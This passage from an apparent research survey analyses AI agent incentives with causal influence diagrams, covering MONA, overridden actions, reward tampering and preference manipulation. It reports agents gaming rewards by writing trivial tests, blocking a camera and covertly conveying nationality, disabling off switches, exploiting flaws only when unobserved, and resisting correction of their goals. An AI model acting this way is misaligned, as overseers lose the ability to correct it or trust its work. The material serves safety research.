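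Designers who want to limit impact can subtract a penalty $\lambda\delta$ from the reward. In the bait model with contrarians in the population, polarising posts then earn $16-\lambda$ and neutral posts earn 10.5, so the recommender switches to neutral posts when $\lambda$ is above 5.5. But the penalty adds an arrow from opinion to the reward. With $\lambda=6$, the recommender shows neutral posts and earns 10.5. If it still showed neutral posts but opinions took the values that polarising posts would have produced, clicks would rise to $10+5\times0.9=14.5$, and the penalty of 6 would reduce the reward to 8.5. The penalised recommender therefore has an instrumental control incentive on opinion, which the original bait recommender lacked, even though it leaves far fewer people polarised.

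Carey concludes that the two remedies suit different problems. If the worry is that the system deliberately manipulates people, designers should remove its incentive to do so and let opinions drift for other reasons, such as users discovering new interests. If politically motivated content creators are driving users to extremism, designers may want the recommender to detect and counteract this, which requires an objective that depends on users' opinions. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes the second approach to human preferences. It compares preferences under a system's policy with those under a baseline policy, and proposes limits on both the total shift and the shift in a single step. These limits apply whether the influence is intentional or a by-product of optimisation.

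Recent definitions of manipulation use other criteria. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as influencing people to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, which is close to influence as a means but adds a condition about the victim. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) instead defines it by the process, as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. A chatbot could have an instrumental control incentive on a user's beliefs and act on it with honest arguments, which would not count as manipulation under either definition. An incentive analysis can thus show why a system would try to change someone's mind, but not whether the method is acceptable.

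Whether an effect counts as a means or a side effect can depend on how someone draws the diagram. Carey's example is a Q-learner, a program that estimates the expected reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the diagram treats the whole program as an agent seeking reward over two steps, a path runs from its action through the next state to the reward, so the next state is a means. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest estimate, its utility depends directly on the present state and the action, and the next state becomes a side effect. The program is the same in both cases, and any harmful influence on the next state may be just as finely tuned to its objective.

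### Path-specific objectives

The redesigned recommender is one instance of a general method. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, divide the agent's environment into ordinary state and "delicate" state $Z$, such as a person's political beliefs. Delicate state is subtle, meaning that it is hard to write a good reward for it, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate influence can easily do harm. The agent should pursue its goal without using $Z$ as a means. To arrange this, the designers score each action $a$ in four steps:

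1. Choose a default action $\bar a$ and a policy for later steps.
2. Work out how $Z$ would develop after the default action. Write the result $Z_{\bar a}$.
3. Work out the utility of action $a$ with $Z_{\bar a}$ in place of the delicate state that $a$ would really produce.
4. Train the agent to choose the action with the highest score.

Since $Z_{\bar a}$ doesn't depend on the action the agent is considering, the agent can't raise its score by changing $Z$. Designers can estimate $Z_{\bar a}$ by simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how $Z$ normally changes, or holding $Z$ at its current value.

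In a small example, such an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent could push them into the river. The delicate state is the person's position, which the designers hold at its present value.

| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | Average with a penalty of 11 for pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
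| Ordinary | pushes, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | normally the long way, but the short way if the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agents never see the penalty, which is used only to judge the results. The third agent sometimes pushes the person by accident and then uses the clear path. It responds to changes in the delicate state without planning to cause them.

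In a second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used a simulated recommender designed by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click become more active, and all users grow more interested in whatever the system shows them. The designers treated preferences as delicate but allowed the recommender to build loyalty through good service. Over 100 random seeds, all three ways of estimating $Z_{\bar a}$ slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time.

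Preferences still drifted. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because the simulated users come to like what they see. An accurate recommender shows users the same topics more often, so it causes faster drift with or without an incentive. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that influence without a motive is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people encounter influences from many directions. But they also consider the case where, as in the bait model, the content that most interests a user happens to be radicalising. They trace this kind of instability to the mutual information that Armstrong and Gorman identified.

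The method requires stability, which is hard to prove. Designers also need a causal graph, some way to observe beliefs or preferences, and a moral judgement about what counts as delicate. Experiments alone can't determine the scores for effects over more than one step, although a simulator can. The matchmaker would face the same difficulty, since the score for a mace match depends on players whom nobody has observed.

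In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) apply path cutting to language models. They train a model to maximise only the reward for its current step, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. Their diagram has no path from a step to later rewards, so the model has no instrumental control incentive on later states. They describe the redesigned recommender as a special case of their method and acknowledge that the model still has an incentive to influence the overseer.

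They also found that the removed behaviour could return. In one test, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary. The training data rewarded decisions that used nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality covertly in its summaries, and the new method prevented this. But when the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the results of a frozen model's loan decisions, the summaries began to convey nationality again through their tone.

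## The same task under different learning algorithms

The two models in the loan experiment worked on the same applications for the same rewards and differed only in their training method. The one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning learned to convey nationality covertly, and the one trained with MONA did not. The full SCIM distinguishes Holtman's factory agents, which share a diagram but have different reward formulas. But agents that learn from the same rewards by different rules can share the full SCIM too.

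### Agents whose actions people override

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose chosen actions aren't always carried out. For example, a human overseer might take over when a self-driving car in training is about to leave the road. What the car learns depends on how its learning algorithm treats the overseer's action.

A modified-action Markov decision process (MAMDP) is an MDP with a modification scheme $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ is executed in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. In an ordinary MDP, this is $\pi(a\mid s)$, the policy's own probability of choosing $a$. The scheme can depend on the whole policy, so it can represent a supervisor who checks how the agent would behave in other states before letting it act. It can also represent broken motors and the errors introduced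 when engineers compress a policy to fit on small hardware. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) extends the model to drones that observe only part of the state and regain control after an override.

Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, keep a table $Q(s,a)$ of estimates of the total discounted reward that follows when action $a$ is executed in state $s$. Suppose that $A_t$ was executed in state $S_t$, and the agent received the reward $R_t$ and reached $S_{t+1}$. With a learning rate $\alpha$, the update is

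$$Q(S_t,A_t)\leftarrow Q(S_t,A_t)+\alpha\big[R_t+\gamma F-Q(S_t,A_t)\big].$$

The algorithms differ only in $F$, the value they give to the next state, except for black-box optimisation, which has no table. Sarsa has two versions here because its usual formula refers to "the next action", which is ambiguous when actions can be overridden.

| Algorithm | Rule | Built-in assumption about overriding |
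|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | $F=\max_a Q(S_{t+1},a)$ | never happens |
| Virtual Sarsa | $F=Q(S_{t+1},A')$, where $A'$ is drawn from the policy | never happens |
| Empirical Sarsa | $F=Q(S_{t+1},A_{t+1})$, where $A_{t+1}$ is the action executed next | happens at later steps, but not at this one |
| Black-box optimisation | try whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward | none |

Without overriding, all four algorithms have the same goal, an optimal policy for the MDP. Langlois and Everitt prove that with overriding, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa still converge to the values of the MDP without overriding, because the equations they solve don't contain $P_A$. The proof requires the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often, which a strict supervisor could prevent. Empirical Sarsa converges if its equations have a solution, which they don't in some MAMDPs.

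### A supervisor who simulates the agent first

Langlois and Everitt built a small test in which an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but ten per cent of the time ends up in the one it didn't choose. It can then complete the task as intended, which earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, or exploit a flaw in the reward function, which earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent ends up in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy before the task starts. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3.

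The Q-learner attributes this loss to "abort", the action that was executed, rather than to "exploit", the action it chose. Occasionally, a random exploratory action in the simulation gets it past the supervisor, and it learns that exploiting the flaw in reality gives a reward of 3. It therefore values choosing reality at $0.9\times3+0.1\times1=2.8$, but it actually gets $0.9\times(-3)+0.1\times1=-2.6$.

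| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploit | exploit | 0.6 |
| Black-box optimisation | reality | complete | exploit | 2.7 |

The averages follow from the rules of the test and leave out exploratory actions. An honest agent would average 1.8. Each algorithm arrived at the same policy in all 100 training runs of ten million steps. Empirical Sarsa accounts for the supervisor's response and avoids reality, but would still try to exploit the flaw if it got there. The black-box optimiser, an evolution strategy that needed far more data, found a policy that behaves well only in the simulation. Langlois and Everitt arguably prefer the two algorithms that earn the least, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, because their failures make the flaw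 in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

### The off switch and the whisky

The same study used two gridworlds that Jan Leike and co-authors had published in 2017. In the first, an agent on its way to a goal passes a cell where it has a 50% chance of being stopped permanently, unless it first presses a button that disables the off switch. In the second, a bottle of whisky on the direct route gives a small reward, but afterwards 90% of the agent's actions are replaced with random ones. Langlois and Everitt shrank the second grid and biased the random actions away from the goal to make learning easier.

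| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |
| Black-box optimisation | yes | no |

Leike and co-authors suggested that Sarsa responds to overriding because it is on-policy, meaning it estimates the value of the policy it follows. Virtual Sarsa is also on-policy, yet it behaves like Q-learning. Sarsa and Virtual Sarsa behave differently because they use different next actions in their updates.

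No algorithm did well on both tests, because each either takes overriding into account or doesn't. Designers can get around this by changing what the agent records. If a Q-learner records the action it chose instead of the one executed, it treats its drunken stumbling as part of the environment's response to its choices and learns to avoid the whisky. This fails if the override depends on anything beyond the policy's action probabilities in the current state, so it wouldn't work for the supervisor who runs simulations.

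Newer algorithms also learn different behavior under the same overrides. In a landing task in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), the algorithms RLIF and RIFT both learned to avoid being overridden, RLIF by staying off the ground and RIFT by landing successfully.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four language models text versions of the 2017 gridworlds without telling them the goal. In the off-switch gridworld, where the maximum on the hidden safety measure is about 40, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41 and GPT-5-mini scored −18. Qwen also came close to the maximum in the whisky gridworld. But its reasoning in the off-switch gridworld showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile, marked "I", for an item to collect, and had walked into it. Leaving an off switch alone is therefore weak evidence about an agent's incentives, unless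 one also knows how the behaviour arose.

### The nodes that separate the diagrams

Langlois and Everitt's basic diagram, with a policy, states, actions and rewards, is the same for an MDP and a MAMDP. To separate the algorithms, they changed what the nodes represent:

- The policy $\Pi$ is the decision node. The actions $A_0,A_1,\dots$ are ordinary nodes, because the agent doesn't fully control them.
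- The modification scheme $P_A$ gets a node with an arrow into $\Pi$. Even an algorithm that never observes the scheme directly ends up with a policy that may depend on it.
- For Empirical Sarsa, the first action is optimised separately, while a fixed policy $\pi'$ governs the later ones.

The diagrams then differ in the arrows from $P_A$ to the actions. The diagram for black-box optimisation has an arrow to every action, the one for Empirical Sarsa has arrows only to later actions, and those for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa have none.

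These arrows determine whether there can be a response incentive on $P_A$, meaning that the best decision depends on the value of $P_A$. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two forms. With an adversarial policy incentive, the agent benefits from shaping its policy to escape an override at the current step, as the black-box optimiser does by behaving well in simulation. The paths $P_A\to A_0$ and $P_A\to\Pi\to A_0$, which meet before any state has changed, make this possible. With an adversarial state incentive, the agent benefits from steering towards states where overrides harm it less, for instance by disabling the off switch. This incentive arises from paths that meet later, such as $P_A\to A_1$ and $P_A\to\Pi\to A_0\to S_1\to A_1$. The diagram for black-box optimisation allows both forms, the diagram for Empirical Sarsa allows only the state incentive, and the diagram for Q-learning and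 Virtual Sarsa allows neither.

The supervisor does override the Q-learner, so the Q-learner's diagram doesn't describe the world accurately. Langlois and Everitt say that their diagrams show the structure an algorithm optimises, which may differ from the structure that generates its data. The Q-learner's forecast of 2.8 is wrong because it leaves out future overrides, just as the forecasts of Holtman's counterfactual planner leave out future updates. The designers of Holtman's planner have to edit a model of the world to produce this omission, whereas a Q-learner has no such model and the omission comes from its update rule.

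Langlois and Everitt first worked out from the equations what each algorithm optimises, and then drew a diagram to match. For Empirical Sarsa they could draw only part of a diagram, because the algorithm's full objective isn't a well-defined optimisation problem.

### Short-sighted learners inside an outer loop

Designers often add a second layer of training that picks the best of several learners. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that this can change what the learners do even though the reward stays the same. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's data that its own behaviour causes. For example, a recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks could improve its score by driving away users who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive to cause such a shift hidden if the learner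 behaves as though the incentive didn't exist, and revealed if the learner would learn to act on it with enough training.

Their test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward at the current step by 0.5 and lowers the reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −0.5. The designers set the discount factor to 0, so that only the present reward counts, and an agent passes the test if it defects.

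Ordinary learners almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Large populations with frequent selection often learned to cooperate. Population-based training ranks learners by their reward on the last step of each interval, when a steady defector earns −0.5 and a steady cooperator earns 0. Selection after every step had the same effect, probably because a learner that cooperates now is likely to have cooperated on the previous step. A supervised-learning test, in which a deliberately bad prediction makes a later target easier to predict, gave similar results.

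In the CID for the short-sighted learner, the decision is a single action and the only utility is the present reward. The action also affects the next reward, but that reward isn't a utility node. In the CID for the outer loop, the decision is which learners to copy, and later rewards are also utility nodes. Both diagrams describe the same game with the same reward table.

Even without an outer loop, a learner can behave differently from what its diagram predicts. Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, though only under starting conditions that Krueger and colleagues chose to favour this. Because the learner tends to repeat its last action, it mostly sees cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0, and defection after defection, which earns −0.5. It wrongly treats this observed difference as the effect of intervening on its action, when switching to cooperation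 would always lower the present reward by 0.5. The path criterion assumes an optimal policy, which this learner doesn't find.

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. Several learners rotate through copies of the environment, changing places after every step, so the benefit of one learner's cooperation goes to the next one to arrive. In the two tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the level of ordinary learners, although populations of ten with selection at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also made Q-learning pass every time.

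In Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommender, population-based training with 20 learners improved accuracy faster but also made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only among learners with more than 60% accuracy. Context swapping did little to reduce it. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable here because the copies of the environment diverge, so the best recommendation in one may be wrong in another.

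### Two training methods for language models

The authors of *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues, wanted the short-sightedness that Krueger and colleagues found hard to preserve. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's action $a_i$ at step $i$ is trained to maximise the present reward plus all discounted later ones. MONA trains it to maximise only

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's judgement, which the paper calls approval.

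The paper contrasts the two methods with a pair of CIDs. In both, the decision node is the single action $a_i$, which affects all later states. The diagram for ordinary training has a utility node for every later reward, while MONA's has utility nodes only for $r^I$ and $r^A$ at step $i$. The theorem states that the ordinary agent "has" a control incentive on every later state and reward. This is too strong, because the proof uses the path criterion, which shows only that the diagram admits such an incentive. The claim about MONA is better supported, because it relies on the absence of a path.

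Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods in three environments, using Gemini 1.5 Flash for the first two and a small gridworld agent for the third.

| Task | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
| Write ten tests, then a program that passes them | trivial tests and bad programs, with a high measured reward | a lower measured reward, but better programs |
| Summarise a loan application, then decide | a reward above 0.4, by using nationality | a reward of about 0.4 |
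| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | blocks the camera and pushes in both boxes | pushes in one box |

In one programming task, sorting a list, the ordinary model wrote the same test ten times with a list that was already sorted, so a program that returned its input unchanged passed. In the loan task, a model that doesn't use nationality can earn an average of at most 0.4 per decision, because the best remaining rule is right 70% of the time and each decision earns 1 or −1.

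The camera task shows most directly that the learning rule matters. Farquhar and colleagues kept the grid and the rewards fixed and varied only the number of steps over which the agent optimised. As this number increased, the agent blocked the camera more often. A MONA agent that started with a policy of always cheating unlearned that policy.

MONA's diagram leaves out a condition that the method depends on. Approval must reflect what the overseer expects to happen, not what an actual or simulated continuation shows. Replacing that expectation with a frozen model's loan decisions caused nationality to reappear in the summaries. The diagram shows approval as a single node, so it looks the same for both versions. The path from the summary through the frozen model's decision to approval would be visible only if that decision had its own node.

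MONA also doesn't stop cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that just lists the expected test answers. It may fail if an agent finds the first step of a longer cheat by chance, or if the agent has learned goals that differ from its training reward. A MONA agent would also be unlikely to learn good strategies that its overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players. In 2025 they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and meant it for much more capable ones.

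### What the decision node stands for

The decision node means something different in each of these analyses.

| Training method | Decision | What counts as utility |
|---|---|---|
| MONA | one action | immediate reward and approval |
| Empirical Sarsa | one action, with the later policy fixed | total reward |
| Black-box optimisation | a whole policy | total reward |
| Population-based training | which learners to copy | performance at the end of an interval |

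*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to choose between such readings. It defines an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. A thermostat fails this test because it would keep switching the heater as before even if someone rebuilt the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together pass, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. By the same reasoning, a reinforcement-learning process is an agent, but the frozen policy it produces generally isn't.

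To apply the test to overriding, one changes the modification scheme and trains again. Black-box optimisation can then produce a different policy, while Q-learning produces the same one, provided it still gets to try every action. Q-learning does adapt when the world responds differently to executed actions, so whether it counts as adaptive depends on which change one makes. A frozen black-box policy would keep behaving well in simulation even if the supervisor stopped checking. The incentive explains why training produced that behaviour, but the policy no longer adjusts its behaviour to the supervisor.

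Kenton and colleagues and *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) both give the policy its own mechanism node, so that one diagram can contain both the policy and the action it governs. Without that node, someone has to recheck which node is the decision whenever the training changes. Suppose an engineer draws a recommender with the choice of one post as the decision and a click on that post as the utility. If a colleague later starts choosing among trained versions by their click rate after a month, that choice is also a decision, and a path runs from it through users' interests to the later clicks.

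## Agents that can influence the reward function they learn or follow

Designers often let a system learn its reward function from people, or leave the function open to later correction. The system's actions can then affect the function used to score it. Several designs are meant to keep the system from exploiting this. Some have different arrows in their causal influence diagrams, which makes them easy to tell apart. Others differ only in probabilities, or in which agent makes a later decision.

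### Frameworks with different arrows

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) presents CIDs of many proposals for building safe and highly capable AI. Its best contrast is between two ways of learning what a person wants. In reward modelling, a person gives feedback on the agent's behaviour, and a model trained on this feedback supplies the reward. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the person and the agent act in the same world for the same reward. Only the person knows the reward, so the agent has to infer it from what the person does.

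| | Reward modelling | CIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Route from the person's preferences to the reward | through the feedback | direct |
| What the person's input affects | the reward | the next state of the world |
| Does the agent see its rewards? | yes | no |

In reward modelling, the feedback depends partly on the agent's past behaviour. A path therefore runs from the agent's action through the feedback to the reward, so the diagram admits an incentive to influence the feedback. In CIRL, the person's actions can affect the reward only by changing the world.

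The diagrams work equally well for systems that answer questions. If traders act on a system's stock price forecasts, a forecast that a share will be worthless may bankrupt the company and so come true. The diagram shows this as a path from the answer through the state of the world to the reward. Stuart Armstrong proposed a counterfactual oracle, which earns its reward in a hypothetical world where nobody reads the answer. Its diagram has two copies of the world, and only the copy that the answer cannot affect has an arrow into the reward.

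All these designs differ in which variables determine the reward. The survey doesn't cover indifference methods such as Holtman's balancing term, which leaves the diagram's arrows unchanged. A single node can also hide a path, as the approval node does in MONA's diagram. In a plain MDP diagram, the state node may include the computer that stores the reward function. To show that the agent could tamper with this computer, the modeller must give the reward function its own node.

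### Rocks and diamonds

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) adds a node $\Theta_t$ to the causal influence diagram to represent the reward function in force at step $t$. The agent's actions can affect $\Theta_t$ and the state $S_t$, and the reward $R_t$ depends on both.

In one gridworld, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward function has two parameters, the reward for each rock in the area and the reward for each diamond, and both can be either 1 or −1. The designers want diamonds, but the initial function mistakenly gives 1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. A user on the agent's direct route corrects both parameters if the agent passes. The agent can also walk around the user, or flip a parameter by stepping on a special tile.

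The designs differ in the function that scores a future state:

- **Standard agent.** The function in force at that future time scores the state. The path $A_1\to\Theta_2\to R_2$ therefore admits an incentive to tamper.
- **Current-reward-function agent.** The function in force now scores every future state. The arrows from $\Theta_2$ and $\Theta_3$ to the rewards disappear, and arrows from $\Theta_1$ replace them, much like the rerouted arrows in the planning diagram of Holtman.
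- **Direct learner.** The user's intended function $\Theta_*$ scores every state. The agent can't see or change $\Theta_*$, but it learns about it from the user's data, which have no arrow into the reward.
- **Counterfactual learner.** The score comes from the function that would have been in force if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. The arrow into the reward starts in a hypothetical copy of the world.

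Optimal agents then behave as follows. The current-reward-function agent appears twice because it can plan in two ways.

| Agent | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Standard | sets both parameters to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current function, foreseeing later changes of goal | avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Current function, ignoring later changes of goal | passes the user, leaves the tiles alone, and collects diamonds |
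| Direct learner | goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual learner | predicts that the safe policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, and collects them |

### Agents that foresee their later goals

An agent that always plans with its current reward function can undo its earlier work when that function changes. For example, it may push rocks into the goal area and, after an update, push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this time-inconsistency (TI). A TI-considering agent takes into account that its later actions will follow other reward functions, while a TI-ignoring agent plans as though its current one will determine all of them.

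A constructed example shows the difference. Suppose the agent will push just one object into the goal area, and walking around the user carries a penalty of 0.1. Both agents score the outcome with the initial reward function.

| First move | TI-ignoring agent's forecast | TI-considering agent's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the user | 1 | −1 |
| Walk around the user | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The TI-considering agent foresees that after the correction it will push a diamond, which is worth −1 under its current reward function, so it avoids the user. The TI-ignoring agent wrongly expects to push a rock whether or not it is corrected, and takes the shorter route.

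In the diagram for the TI-considering agent, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues treat each later decision as another agent's and mark it with a different colour. The path $A_1\to\Theta_2\to A_2\to S_3\to R_3$ then shows how the first agent could protect its goal by preserving $\Theta_2$, so that the second agent will choose an action that the first agent's reward function scores highly. In the diagram for the TI-ignoring agent, all decisions belong to one agent, and there is no arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $A_2$.

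The missing arrow is enough to tell the two published diagrams apart, but arrows alone don't determine the incentive. Suppose we restore the arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $A_2$ in the TI-ignoring agent's diagram, so that the agent sees the new function but still chooses $A_2$ by the old one. The path from $\Theta_2$ to utility is then complete, but the agent gains nothing by influencing $\Theta_2$, because it can disregard what it sees. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues give a general rule that if every path from a node to utility passes through the agent's own decisions, the agent's only reason to influence the node is to make it more informative about something else. With the same arrows, the agent can therefore have an incentive to preserve $\Theta_2$ if a later self with other goals chooses $A_2$, but has none if the present agent chooses it. The colour of the decision node shows which of them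 chooses.

The analysis also relies on three assumptions about missing arrows:

1. The reward function is private, so it affects the world only through the agent's actions, much as Holtman's condition C2 requires. Otherwise the agent might change its function to convince others that it will cooperate.
2. The function carries no information about how the world will change. Otherwise a TI-considering agent might modify it to learn from the user's reaction. TI-ignoring agents don't need this assumption.
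3. The function scores states of the world and places no value on which function is in force later.

Which way of planning is better depends on the purpose. A TI-considering agent protects its reward function from accidental changes, but also from changes by its users. A TI-ignoring agent accepts corrections but has no reason to seek them. In the gridworld, it collects diamonds only because the user is on its route, and it would collect rocks if the user stood in a far corner. TI-ignoring agents can also be simpler to program, since they don't have to predict future reward functions or work backwards from the last step to find out what each later self would do. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore time-inconsistency and some versions of Sarsa may take it into account, which fits how these algorithms behave in the off-switch gridworld.

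### From self-modification to a practical test

The idea of judging changes by present goals is older than CIDs. Jürgen Schmidhuber used it for the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is useful by its current goal. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent that judges changes this way will not choose to modify its utility function if it modifies itself only when doing so strictly increases the value it expects.

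*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) removed this proviso and compared three agents that can rewrite themselves. A "hedonistic" agent scores the future with its future utility function, so it does best by installing one that always returns the maximum. A chess program of this kind would exploit a bug in its text interface to install such a function, and could then stop trying to win at chess. An "ignorant" agent doesn't foresee the effects of self-modification, so it is indifferent to them and might damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent, the forerunner of the TI-considering agent, makes only changes that are harmless as measured by its original goal. But it resists correction by its designers, and if it is supposed to learn its goal over time, it may turn itself into an agent that no longer learns.

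Ten years later, *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turned the idea into a training method for neural networks. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the method trains two copies of the agent for a while, one with the experience and one without. It then scores both copies with the agent's current value estimate and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score.

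The tests include a version of rocks and diamonds in which a switch raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to 10. The ordinary learner exploits the switch. In this task and the six others, an agent using the new method performs about as well as one trained on the true reward. But the method needs initial data without reward hacking. For rocks and diamonds, this data came from a safe version of the grid with no switch. In a task about moving a box, the method didn't help at all without such data, but 300 training steps in a safe version were enough in every run.

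Like a TI-considering agent, the method predicts how the agent's later policy would change and scores that policy with the agent's present values, so it should have the same weakness. In these tests the agent began with a preference for diamonds. If it had begun with the mistaken preference for rocks, a correction would have lowered its score, and it would probably have rejected the correction. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong initial estimate can entrench bad preferences.

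### When people's preferences change

Judging by the initial function can also go wrong when the function represents what a person wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob's original preferences score this influence at −100 a step, while his preferences as a conspiracy theorist score it at 100. A system that maximises Bob's approval at each moment will influence him, because the later gains outweigh the first loss. A system that maximises his initial preferences leaves him alone if he starts with his original preferences. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training begins, this second system keeps him one, and turns him back into one if he changes his mind.

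A system can cause someone to lose the preferences it serves. Suppose Derek wants to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that maximises his initial preferences encourages him to write poetry and keeps him at it, although by then he would score each further step at −10.

Outcomes are scored only by Derek's initial preferences, so the system has no direct incentive to change his preferences. They change as a side effect of making him a poet. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition of an influence incentive that covers this case. Under their definition, the incentive exists if every optimal policy makes preferences develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. They compared eight possible objectives and found that each one either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious objective requires a policy to score at least as well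 as inaction under every reward function the person could have. In Bob's case, only inaction meets this requirement.

### Learning a hidden reward

The two learners among the reward-tampering designs have a reason to seek correction that the TI-ignoring agent lacks. For these learners, every path from the user's data to the reward passes through the agent's later decisions. By the rule about such paths, the agent can gain from influencing the data only by making them more informative. This is usually welcome, but an agent might also get information by forcefully interrogating the user.

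In direct learning, the designers have to specify how the user's data relate to the intended reward, because the agent never observes that reward and so can't learn the relation from experience. If the designers get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. A counterfactual learner avoids this problem, but may ignore a correction that people would not have made under the safe policy. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues propose combining the designs, so that the agent learns a hidden reward but ignores future changes to the learning process when it plans. If the learning goes wrong, people can then replace the process without the agent resisting.

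### Riggable and unriggable learning

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) ask when an agent can steer what it learns about its own reward. In their example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a reward function. The banker function $R_B$ always gives a reward of 10, and the doctor function $R_D$ always gives 1. The four possible worlds differ in what each parent would answer. In BD, for example, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor".

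The child's learning rule stays the same throughout. Only the probabilities of the four worlds change.

| Probabilities of BB, BD, DB, DD | Expected reward, asking the mother | Expected reward, asking the father | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½, 0, 0, ½ | 5.5 | 5.5 | uninfluenceable |
| ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 5.5 | 5.5 | unriggable but influenceable |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 10 | 1 | riggable |

A process is uninfluenceable if the world alone determines the reward function and the agent merely finds out about it. Formally, there must be a rule $\eta$ that gives the probability of each reward function $R$ in each world $\mu$, such that for every history $h$ of actions and observations

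$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

When the parents are sure to agree, such a rule exists, because either answer reveals which world the child is in. When all four worlds are equally likely, no such rule exists, because it would have to assign both banker and doctor to BD. If the mother says "banker", the child is in BB or BD and becomes a banker for certain. If the father says "doctor", the child is in BD or DD and becomes a doctor for certain.

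Unriggability is a weaker condition on averages. It requires the expected reward function,

$$\sum_{h}P(h\mid\pi)\sum_{R}P(R\mid h)\,R,$$

to be the same for every policy $\pi$, and this must also hold from any point partway through. With four equally likely worlds, the expected function is $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ whichever parent the child asks. If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", it is $R_B$ or $R_D$, and the child simply picks a career by picking a parent. (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues describe uninfluenceable learning as learning whose expected output doesn't depend on the agent's actions. By these definitions, that is unriggability.)

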